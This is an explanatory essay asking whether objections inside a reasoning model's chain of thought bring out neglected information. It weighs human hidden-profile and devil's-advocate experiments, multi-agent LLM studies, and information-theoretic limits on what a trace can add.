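# Does simulated internal dissent in reasoning models surface unshared information?

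## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers usually train it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. The trace often reads like an argument among several people, in which one proposes something and another objects. Stasser and Titus (1985) proposed in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* that discussions in real groups dwell on what the members already have in common, at the expense of what only one of them knows. The question here is whether an objection inside a single model's trace brings out information that would otherwise have gone unused.

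Suppose someone asks a model how long a night train takes if it leaves Paris at 22:40 on Saturday 28 March 2026 and reaches Nice at 06:10 on Sunday. An invented trace might run:

> From 22:40 to 06:10 is seven and a half hours. Wait, that can't be right. The clocks go forward in France that night, so one hour drops out. The journey takes six and a half hours.

The answer is correct, and the sentence in the middle seems to have helped, though it contains no fact about trains or clocks. It may have prompted the model to search for one. Or the model may have been going to mention the clocks anyway, and produced the sentence first because corrections in its training text often begin that way.

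The extra words may also have helped regardless of what they meant. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a study of why reasoning helps models with simple factual questions, distinguishes two mechanisms. The first is a "computational buffer", in which the model carries out hidden computation while it generates text, and this can help whatever the text means. The second is "factual priming", in which writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. If the buffer explains why the extra words helped in the train example, another sentence of about the same length might have helped just as much.

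### Traces, voices and the context window

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates reasoning with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and forced the clues to fit that answer. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as possible answers, checked each against the clues, and chose coffee beans.

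In that trace, the model weighs alternatives but doesn't really object to anything. Simulated dissent means only those passages in one model's trace where one line of thought questions or contradicts another. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the larger claim in its title, but it also draws a similar distinction between "perspective shifts", where a trace explores another viewpoint, and "conflicts of perspectives", where it sharply contrasts competing ones. The paper quotes examples from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The model wrote "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene" while working on a chemistry problem, and "Wait, that's not a word" while rewriting a sentence. No second model took part in either case, so "voice" is only a convenient name for a line of thought in the text and does not imply a speaker.

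These voices can draw on two sources of information, the context window and the model's weights. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of the company's developer documentation, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The thinking also counts towards the window's limit. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token can draw on everything already in the window. By the time the trace above reaches "Wait", the window holds the question and the first calculation. The weights are the connection strengths that training adjusted, and they carry whatever the model learned from its training text. A search engine or another tool can supply more information, but its results have to enter the window too.

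Evidence of this kind calls for caution because people do not always see the trace itself. Anthropic's API, for instance, can return a summary of the model's thinking, followed by the answer. The summary could omit an objection or make it sound firmer than it was.

### The hidden profile

Stasser and Titus call information shared if every member of a group knows it before discussion starts, and unshared if only one member does. Many facts fall between these extremes, but the two are enough to construct a hidden profile, a task in which the shared information favours a wrong option and members can identify the right one only by pooling their unshared information.

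Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built such a trap for language models in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, and it became part of their benchmark, HiddenBench. Four agents, each a separate instance of a model with its own prompt, play village leaders planning an evacuation. They can send people to West City over a bridge, to East Town through a tunnel, or to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails.

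All four receive the same nine facts. Three describe the routes. The other six are that most villagers can leave by car, that elderly people and children may need help walking, that hotels in West City are ready with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the driveway to North Hill. On this evidence, North Hill looks like the worst choice by far, because everyone would have to walk there, including those who need help, and they would be less comfortable once they arrived.

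Each agent then gets one more fact, which it alone holds.

| Agent | Private fact | Why it does not point to North Hill by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge | The bridge is still passable |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | This agent does not know how high the river stands |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | A truck on its way is no reason to avoid East Town |
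| 4 | The supply truck reported a fire blocking all traffic | This agent does not know where the truck was |

Together, the four facts lead to a different answer. The river is already just below the bridge, so the release from the dam will flood the bridge, which rules out West City. The truck is in the tunnel and there is a fire where the truck is, so the tunnel is closed, which rules out East Town. That leaves the walk up North Hill, which is the right answer.

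Each of those eliminations needs two facts from two different agents. If only agents 1 and 2 share their facts, the group will reasonably rule out West City and send the village towards a burning tunnel. Partial sharing can therefore leave a group just as wrong as before, but with better-sounding reasons. The agents also have no obvious reason to ask for more, because the experimenters do not tell them that their information differs.

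The condition is easy to write down. Let S be the set of shared facts, uᵢ the private fact of agent i, r the right option, and f the process by which an agent turns information into a choice. The task is a hidden profile when

f(S ∪ {uᵢ}) ≠ r for every agent i, while f(S ∪ {u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄}) = r.

(The formula that Li and colleagues print is weaker, since it asks only that at least one agent start out wrong. Their description of the task, and their instructions for generating new ones, make the stronger demand.)

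The second half of the condition describes the full profile, a comparison in which one decision-maker receives all the facts at once. Without this comparison, a group's wrong decision would be hard to interpret because the puzzle might be too difficult even with all the facts. Li and colleagues therefore treat a task they generate as unsuitable if agents with the full profile solve it less than about 80% of the time, or if agents with partial facts solve it more than about 20% of the time before talking. A pooling failure occurs when a group's members together hold enough facts to make the right decision but still make the wrong one.

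Private information creates the trap only when its distribution is lopsided, as Stasser and Titus show with a simple count. Suppose three people are choosing between A and B, with seven facts in favour of A, four in favour of B, and every fact equally convincing. All three know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A, and the other six facts for A are split among them, two each. Each person then counts three facts for A against four for B and prefers B, although the group as a whole holds seven for A and four for B. If B's facts are split too, so that each person has three for A and two for B, much of the information is still unshared, but everyone prefers A from the start, so the better option is not hidden.

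Their example also differs from the evacuation in a way that matters for single models. The facts about A and B only need to be added up, whereas the evacuation facts have to be considered together. Even after all four are stated, someone still has to work out that high water plus a dam release means a flooded bridge.

### One model has no private documents

When one model simulates the four village leaders in a single trace, its prompt contains all thirteen facts. Each voice has access to all of these facts and to everything the other voices have said so far, so none holds a private document. This corresponds to the experiment's full-profile condition, which is the control. A pooling failure in the strict sense cannot happen there, and applying results about groups of agents to the voices inside one trace is an inference.

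The problem already arises among separate models. In multi-agent debate, several model instances, each with its own context, exchange arguments before settling on an answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that members with the same prompt and knowledge will seldom have context that the others lack. Such gaps are probably more common when agents use different tools or act in different environments. Voices in a trace have even more in common, because they come from one set of weights and share one context window.

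Authentic dissent is also harder to apply as a concept to reasoning models. Among people, it means disagreement by someone who holds the dissenting view, rather than someone the group has assigned to argue it. When the same weights produce both the claim and the objection, it is unclear what would count as holding either.

The original idea still partly applies to a single model, because a model can have a sentence in its context window and give it almost no weight when working out an answer. For a single model, then, unshared information is information it has but has not yet brought into its reasoning. That definition still covers several different situations, which small changes to the train question can distinguish.

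### What "unshared" could mean for one model

(a) *A fact in the prompt that the reasoning has not used.* Suppose the question had mentioned, among details about the dining car and seat reservations, that the clocks go forward that night. The first calculation omits the clock change, and the objection adds it. This case is the closest to a hidden profile, since an experimenter who planted the fact knows where it was and can check when the trace first uses it. One of the DeepSeek-R1 lines that Kim and colleagues quote appears to be an example: "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original." The objection compares a draft with a sentence that was already in the prompt.

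(b) *Knowledge in the weights that the model has not yet recalled.* The question as first put gives only a date, so the model has to recall from training that French clocks change on the last Sunday in March. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) offers a way to tell whether a model has stored such a fact. By its definition, a model encodes a fact if more than half of its gradable responses reproduce the fact on at least one test that imitates the text it probably learned from. The model knows the fact only if it passes the same mark on every question about it, across different phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model may encode the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there. If it can answer only after thinking, reasoning has helped it recall a fact it had already encoded.

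These tests use only a model's outputs, so they apply to models whose weights are secret, though Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can miss a fact the model encodes. *Inside-Out* (2025) instead examines the model's internals. It defines hidden knowledge as present when some function of a model's internal workings ranks right answers above wrong ones better than any function of what the model expresses.

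(c) *A consequence that the model has not yet derived.* Here the times and the clock change are both stated, but the model hasn't subtracted the hour. The conclusion is new to a reasoner that has not drawn it, even though it adds nothing logically to the premises, just as the flooded bridge is news to village leaders who have heard about the river and the dam. This case can be hard to distinguish from recall. "The clocks go forward that night" could be a memory about that particular date, or the result of combining a remembered rule with a calendar. Calderon and colleagues face the same difficulty, so they switch thinking off when they test for encoding, because a correct answer might otherwise come from inference or an educated guess.

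(d) *A fact that the model does not have at all.* Perhaps engineering works have pushed that night's arrival back to 07:25, and neither the prompt nor the training text mentions it. Internal argument cannot surface this fact. A sceptical voice might remark that timetables change, and a model with a search tool could then look it up, but the fact would then come from outside the model. The model could also make up a delay. An invented delay can look as well informed as a remembered clock change, so a new statement does not by itself show that information has surfaced. Missing facts fall outside the definition of unshared information, but any test of internal dissent still has to distinguish invention from recall.

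### Disagreement, new material and the answer

Later evidence bears on three separate questions. Does the trace contain disagreement? Does the disagreement bring in something new? And does the new material change the answer? It is tempting to let a yes to one stand in for the others, and the train example shows why that fails. Consider a different continuation:

> Wait, that can't be right. From 22:40 to midnight is an hour and twenty minutes, and then another six hours ten. Seven and a half hours, yes.

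This trace contains disagreement, at least in form, and the disagreement prompts a check that could have caught an arithmetic error. But the trace never mentions the clock change, and its answer remains wrong. A trace can also mention the clock change without any objection nearby, for example by opening with "The clocks go forward that night". Or an objection can correctly mention the clock change, and the final answer can still be seven and a half hours.

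A careful reader with a clear definition can find disagreement by reading the trace. To decide whether the disagreement brought in anything new, the reader has to compare it with the prompt and everything earlier in the trace, and check that the new statement is true. Reading cannot show whether the disagreement caused the answer to change. Suppose two models both produce the first trace, word for word. If the objection and the remark about the clocks are deleted and each model carries on from there, one might answer seven and a half hours while the other still answers six and a half. The passage would then have made a difference only in the first model. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a written trace reflects what produced the answer, so two identical traces can differ in faithfulness.

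Performed disagreement is text that has the form of a critique but neither adds information nor affects the answer. Both conditions are needed because a passage can add no information and still change the answer. For example, if a model has correctly arrived at six and a half hours, a bare "Wait, that can't be right" might make it return to seven and a half.

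## Experiments on how human groups share information and use dissent

In experiments with people, researchers can choose what each person knows and then observe whether they tell the group. Stasser and Titus did this with students at Miami University, who met in groups of four to pick the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. Candidates B and C each had four good points, eight neutral ones and four bad ones, so anyone who saw all the points should have preferred A.

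In 18 of the groups, every student saw all the information. The other groups faced a hidden profile. In the "consensus" version, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones, so every member had the same reason to prefer B. In the "conflict" version, two members' sheets favoured B and the other two favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this split to stop groups from settling early and to bring out more facts. They warned all the students that others might have information they lacked, and collected the sheets before the discussion, so the students had to talk from memory.

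When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 hidden-profile groups. Discussion did not correct individual preferences either. In the consensus version, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. The planned conflict did not help. In that version 12% of groups chose A, compared with 24% in the consensus version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

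Seven hidden-profile groups chose correctly, and each included at least two members who already preferred A. Initial support decided most of the other cases too. When three of the four members agreed at the start, their candidate won in 24 of 25 groups. The students also wrote down what they remembered, once before the discussion and once after. Afterward, those in the hidden-profile groups remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but showed no reliable gain on his bad points, which other members could have told them.

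*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts only one member knew, a gap of about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were also about eight times less likely to find the right option than groups with full information. Conflicting goals don't seem to explain these failures. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, all members had the same preferences and a financial incentive to choose well, but groups still picked the worse option most of the time.

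### Why shared facts come up more often

Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each member mentions any given fact they hold with probability p, independently of the others. A fact that only one member holds then comes up with probability p. A fact that all n members hold stays out of the discussion only if all n of them fail to mention it, so it comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

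If each of four group members independently has a 0.3 chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76, compared with 0.30 for a fact only one member knows. This gap appears even if members have no preference for familiar facts, because more people can mention the shared fact.

Applying the same 0.3 to the consensus version of the student election shows how this affects the decision. The figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that all good and bad points count equally and that nobody forgets anything. A member starts with two of A's good points and all four bad ones, and hears an average of 1.8 of the other six good points, which gives A a balance of −0.2. For B, the same member starts with four good points and one bad one, and hears an average of 0.9 of the three remaining bad ones, which gives B a balance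 of 2.1. B is still well ahead after an honest discussion. If p is the chance that a member mentions a given point, A's balance is 6p − 2 and B's is 3 − 3p, so A overtakes B only when p is above 5/9. Members would have to mention more than half of what they know, including facts that count against their own favourite.

Stasser and Titus doubted that people do this. They argued that members recall facts supporting their preferred option more easily than facts opposing it, and that people in a debate are expected to argue for their own preference. Both effects would lower p for the facts the group most needs.

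The low chance that an unshared fact comes up may harm group decisions more than the imbalance between shared and unshared facts. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had three-person groups work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on shared facts, as usual, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, also concluded that groups seem to suffer from pooling too little information rather than from focusing on what they share.

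For a single reasoner, n is 1, so the two probabilities are equal, but a relevant fact still has a 1 − p chance of never coming up.

### Judging facts by a first preference

A second cause operates inside individuals. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003), participants worked alone. They first read incomplete information about job candidates, then read the record of an invented discussion that included every fact. Most of those whose initial information had been misleading still did not choose the right candidate. They rated facts that supported their first preference as better information than facts that contradicted it, and this bias helped to explain why they stayed with the wrong choice.

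Reading an invented discussion still exposes people to some group influence, because they see others confirming certain facts. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, replaced the discussion with plain lists. Students chose among three applicants for a professorship, with the facts spread over three one-page lists. Sixteen students read one misleading list, named a favourite and then received the other two lists. Only 25% of them chose the best applicant, although they could consult all three lists. Another 18 students received the same three lists together and made no early choice, and 78% of them chose the best applicant. Students who read one complete list without the repetitions did about as well, at 87%.

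The samples are small, and the students who chose early saw their first list labelled as their own information, while the others saw it labelled as a colleague's. People tend to value their own information more highly, so the early choice may not account for the whole 53-point gap.

Even so, the effect is large enough that groups can choose wrongly after sharing everything. If only a quarter of fully informed members recognise the right answer, a three-person majority vote will be right with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16%. If one correct member could always persuade the other two, the figure would rise to 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, which would still leave about four groups in ten with the wrong applicant. Faulmüller and colleagues also ran real three-person groups on the same material, and one group out of 15 succeeded.

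Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people quickly accept facts that fit what they already think and examine other facts more closely, which turns up more weaknesses and makes those facts look worse. This could produce the bias even in people who aren't being defensive. Being in a majority may strengthen it, since Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found a stronger bias in how majority members judged unshared facts in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*.

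This second cause requires only a set of facts and an early favourite, so it could affect a lone reasoner. Applying it to language models is an inference from studies of people. A prompt that contains all the facts most resembles the condition in which students received three lists at once, and most of those students succeeded. The risk would arise if a model settled on an answer in the first lines of its trace and then judged the rest of the prompt, and any later objection, in light of that answer.

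### Groups whose members really disagree

Conflict may have failed to help in the student election because handing out different sheets doesn't reliably give people different opinions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, avoided this problem by asking people for their preferences before forming the groups.

Their participants acted as a committee choosing a long-distance pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the other three had four good and six bad. But each member's sheet listed only three good points and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each rival. Having four candidates mattered because three people could each prefer a different wrong one.

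| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Comparison: every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The dissenters in the second row preferred a wrong candidate and had no better evidence than anyone else, since every sheet had the same balance of good and bad points. Disagreement still seems to have helped, although three quarters of the groups in that row failed. Of the human experiments, this one comes closest to showing a mistaken objection setting off a useful search. The evidence is moderate, because the difference between 7% and 26% only just passes the usual test of significance and the experimenters could not assign people to groups entirely at random.

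Videotapes of the discussions suggest that dissent worked by making groups discuss the information more thoroughly. Groups with some disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups without any. They also brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54%, and repeated it about twice as often. One group that agreed from the start stopped once its members found they had the same favourite, without mentioning a single fact about anybody.

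However, discussing more information did not reliably lead to better decisions. Groups in which all three members disagreed mentioned 74% of the information, compared with 67% for groups with a lone dissenter, but were correct about as often (43% and 44%). Having a member who was right from the start raised the success rate from 26% to 62%, although the discussion was no longer and did not cover noticeably more information. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had predicted this improvement, reasoning that such a member would propose the best candidate and defend the choice. For a single model, the corresponding benefit would come from a voice that proposes the right answer rather than one that only doubts the wrong one.

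### The devil's advocate

Real disagreement isn't always available, so organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever he or she believes. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found such techniques improve group decisions. They add that the improvement might come from the structure these techniques impose on a meeting rather than from the dissent.

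Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. Each participant took a position on compensation in a case and read arguments that supposedly came from other members but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In the dissent conditions, a third argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this person meant it and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and coders separated their own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

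*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of the two, the devil's advocate appeared mainly to make people shore up the view they already had. Nemeth and colleagues then measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced, and varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion, which could match the assigned position, contradict it or remain unknown. Authentic dissent worked better than every version of the devil's advocate. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth attributes the difference to the fact that a person who truly believes something else stimulates one's own thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

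If the same words have different effects, the difference must come partly from what listeners believe about the speaker. The result is hard to apply to a reasoning trace, where no separate listener judges whether the objector is sincere, so it doesn't establish that simulated dissent must be weak because nobody "means" it. The experiments also measured thoughts and solutions, which can improve without any pooling of information, and did not plant facts to check whether they surfaced.

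A related procedure makes members argue for particular options. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups using this procedure discussed more information, both shared and unshared, than groups that talked freely. But they did not make better decisions, and Faulmüller and colleagues suggest this may be because members were attached to their first preferences.

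### A second opinion from the same person

In all these experiments the dissent came from somebody else, or appeared to. The nearest human counterpart to simulated dissent is a person who answers a question and then comes up with a second answer to compare with the first. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people to guess quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked them, without warning, to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Averaging in an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess, and a second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and found the benefit at both intervals.

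In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked participants to challenge their own guesses about the dates of historical events. After guessing a date, they had to assume it was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether it was too early or too late, and guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy more after these instructions than when participants made a second guess without them.

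The arithmetic shows where such a gain comes from. If the two guesses miss the truth by e₁ and e₂, then

((e₁ + e₂)/2)² = (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − (e₁ − e₂)²/4.

The left side is the squared error of the average. The right side is the mean of the two squared errors, minus a term that grows as the guesses move apart. For example, Newton's *Principia* came out in 1687. If someone guesses 1720, then argues against that guess and changes it to 1670, the first guess is 33 years late and the second is 17 years early, but their average, 1695, is only 8 years late. If the second guess were 1740 instead, both guesses would be too late, and their average would be off by 43 years, which is worse than the first guess alone.

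This person may have remembered nothing new about Newton. Averaging alone can improve accuracy if the second guess errs in a different direction, so a more accurate average doesn't prove that arguing against oneself surfaced a new fact. The method also works only for answers that can be averaged, which excludes a choice between a bridge and a tunnel. A model that replaces its first answer with its second gets no benefit from averaging.

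### Discussions with a language model as facilitator

Two experiments from 2026 added a language model to human group discussions. The model was meant to improve the discussion but had no information about the options. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6 overall, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, but Myloria scored highest on every member's sheet.

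In 70 of these groups, the model GPT-4o acted as facilitator and posted a message every 90 seconds. It was instructed to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep a tally of pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator, a single reminder to share information, or no help. The groups with the model mentioned about three more of the 30 possible facts than the groups with no help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the model, compared with 39% of the groups with no help. The model seems to have achieved this largely by addressing quiet members by name.

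Yet only 23% of the groups with the model chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, and the four conditions did not differ reliably. Alsobay and colleagues also worked out which city each group would have chosen by adding up the facts it had mentioned. On that basis, 63% of the groups with the model should have picked Eldoron, so at least 40% mentioned enough facts to favour the right city but chose another. The groups' choices also followed the facts about Myloria more closely than the facts about Eldoron. This is consistent with members judging what they heard by their first preference, although Alsobay and colleagues offer the analysis only as a description.

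Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three choosing among candidates for a faculty post. In the groups with a facilitator, GPT-5 rated how useful three kinds of intervention would be after each message: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message in favour of an alternative. It intervened only if one scored above 70 out of 100. Everyone saw the interventions in 46 groups, each member had a private facilitator in another 46, and the remaining 46 had no facilitator. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the groups without a facilitator (33%), and in 26 of the groups with each kind of facilitator (57%).

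More disclosure only partly explains the improvement in decisions. Six of the best candidate's ten attributes were private, with each member holding two. Groups without help revealed 1.7 of these six on average, groups with the shared facilitator 2.3, and groups with private facilitators 1.9. Only the increase to 2.3 was statistically significant. The private facilitators therefore improved decisions as much as the shared one did, without clearly increasing what people disclosed about the best candidate.

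Some of the improvement may have come from increased agreement alone. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate was a failure. Both kinds of facilitator led to about 60% more messages expressing agreement, and to more unanimous votes. A facilitator could raise the score by persuading the third member of a group in which the other two already favored the best candidate.

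The task was also easier than the city task, in which every sheet in Alsobay and colleagues' groups pointed to the same wrong city. Here, the three members' sheets each pointed to a different one of the three candidates, so one sheet must have pointed to the best. That member could have found the answer alone, so the task isn't a hidden profile under the strict definition. These groups seem closer to the pilot-selection groups that had a correct member from the start, which succeeded 62% of the time without a facilitator. The difference between the tasks could account for much of the difference in results, though the facilitators also differed in their underlying model and in how they decided when to speak.

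Most participants with a facilitator saw at least one devil's advocate message, so the facilitator's overall effect includes any effect of assigned dissent. But nearly all of them also saw a summary, and Córdova and colleagues did not test the interventions separately. A summary that put the scattered facts side by side might have had the same effect without any dissent.

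## What disagreement inside one model can add in theory

A model computes its trace from the prompt, its weights and the random numbers used to choose among likely next tokens. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory about mutual information, therefore limits what any argument inside the trace can achieve. The mutual information I(Y;X) is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

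Let Y be a fact about the world, X the prompt and weights together, and T the trace. The random numbers have no connection with Y, so anything T reveals about Y must come from X:

I(Y;T) ≤ I(Y;X).

Suppose engineering works may have delayed the night train to Nice, and nothing in the prompt or the weights favours an arrival at 06:10 over one at 07:25. Then I(Y;X) is zero, and so is I(Y;T). A sceptical voice might bring up engineering works in 30% of traces, but it would do so equally often on nights with works and on nights without. Some traces will contain the right time by luck, but the model can't tell which. Extra voices cannot supply a fact the model doesn't have at all, which is sense (d) of "unshared", but a search result can, because it becomes part of X.

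In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) apply the same inequality to groups of models. If agents compute their messages M from a context C, then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), so a single agent with the whole context could in principle do at least as well as the group. They also gave single agents and groups equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39% correct, pairs of debaters 38%, and teams that included an appointed sceptic about 37%. With 100 tokens, debaters averaged 37% and single agents 29%, but Tran and Kiela consider that budget too small for useful reasoning.

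Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, makes the stronger claim that each further round of a closed debate can, on average, only lose information about the evidence. The proof assumes that each round depends only on the previous one. This assumption doesn't fit a single trace, because the prompt stays in the context window and a later objection can return to a sentence that earlier passages ignored. The overall limit still applies to a trace, but the proof doesn't show that a trace loses information steadily.

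### Information that is present but out of reach

Mutual information takes no account of how hard it is to get from X to Y. An encrypted message carries as much of it as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead measure information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use. A predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and its surprise is −log of the probability it gave to the true one. Let H_V(Y|X) be the average surprise of the best predictor in V that sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) that of the best predictor in V that sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

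I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing X can increase it.

The number 8051 is the product of two primes, and an observer who can only read last digits has to find the last digit of the smaller one. Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If the four endings are equally likely and the endings of the two factors are independent, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The final 1 of 8051 provides no usable information, because 1 × 1, 3 × 7, 7 × 3 and 9 × 9 all end in 1, even though the whole number completely determines the answer. Writing "83 × 97" beside it adds no new fact about the world, but the observer can now read off the 3, so the usable information rises to 2 bits.

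A reasoning model is in some ways both the observer and the person who did the factoring. It performs a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve a wider paradox in much the same way, by assuming that the observer has limited computing power. By the classical measures, deterministic processing cannot add information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and the program AlphaZero reached superhuman play starting from only the rules of its games.

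Disagreement might be especially useful to such an observer, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than finding the factors of 8,051. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model cannot create information it lacks by judging its own output, but they start from the observation that models often verify answers better than they generate them. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in recall. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when a question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. But when models could choose from a list, none of the 13 tested had noticeably more trouble with reversed questions. A voice that only proposes another candidate could therefore help the model recognise an answer it would not otherwise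 have produced.

The limiting argument does not rule out surfacing information that is "unshared" in the other three senses, because in each of them X already determines the answer. The factoring example is a case of sense (c), a consequence the model hasn't derived.

Tran and Kiela distinguish the full context C from the degraded version that a model effectively uses when the text is long or full of distractions. The inequality guarantees that C is at least as informative as any messages computed from it, but the degraded version may be less informative than those messages. By extension, for sense (a), a neglected fact in the prompt, a passage that repeats the fact just before the model needs it could help, even though the fact was already in the context window. *PACE* (2026) makes the same exception, limiting the bound to cases where the total reasoning budget is fixed and a single agent's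 reasoning does not deteriorate over longer contexts.

Sense (b), stored knowledge that the model has not recalled, has the most direct evidence. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that it had not encoded. The 5–20% does not necessarily contradict the limit, because the model could have inferred or guessed those facts, or the tests could have failed to detect that it had encoded them.

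However, this recovery need not involve disagreement. *Thinking to Recall* reports an experiment that replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On a set of hard factual questions, accuracy was 26% with this filler, compared with 21% without reasoning. In another test, the model answered with reasoning switched off but was given a short list of facts from its original trace. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning over repeated attempts. Traces that contained a false intermediate fact were more likely to end in a false answer, so a simulated voice that fills a gap with an invented fact can make the answer worse.

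### When every voice can read every fact

In human groups, a fact that several members know has more chances to come up than a fact only one member knows. Inside a trace, no fact has this disadvantage, because every voice can read everything. Suppose again that each member or voice mentions any fact with probability 0.3. In the evacuation task, each of the four decisive facts has one holder, so all four come up with probability 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If four voices can each mention all four facts, and do so independently, any one fact comes up with probability 0.76 and all four with probability 0.76⁴, or about 33%.

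The improvement depends on the voices being independent. If they all omit the same facts, which is plausible because they come from the same weights, four voices do no better than one, and the chance falls back below 1%.

Other causes of failure, such as attachment to a first answer, do not depend on who holds which fact, so they could persist in a single model. People in hidden-profile experiments seem to judge evidence by how well it fits the answer they already prefer. If a model does the same with an answer it has already written, a fact should change the outcome less often when it appears after that answer than before it.

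*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) offers some early evidence from three small open models. The models answered the same questions over several rounds, and the experimenters sometimes forced an answer before a model had written any reasoning in the new round. When a model went on to keep its previous answer, the forced answer already matched it 97–99% of the time. Both a first-answer bias and well-founded confidence would produce this pattern. When models working alone changed their answers, the forced answer matched the new one only 13–35% of the time, so most of those changes seem to have happened while the model was writing.

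Repetition may also distort the result. A trace that mentions the hotels in West City five times and the high river once contains no more evidence for West City than a trace that mentions each once. If models give repeated facts extra weight, voices that restate one another's points would make the answer worse. In that case, deleting the repetitions but keeping every fact should change some answers.

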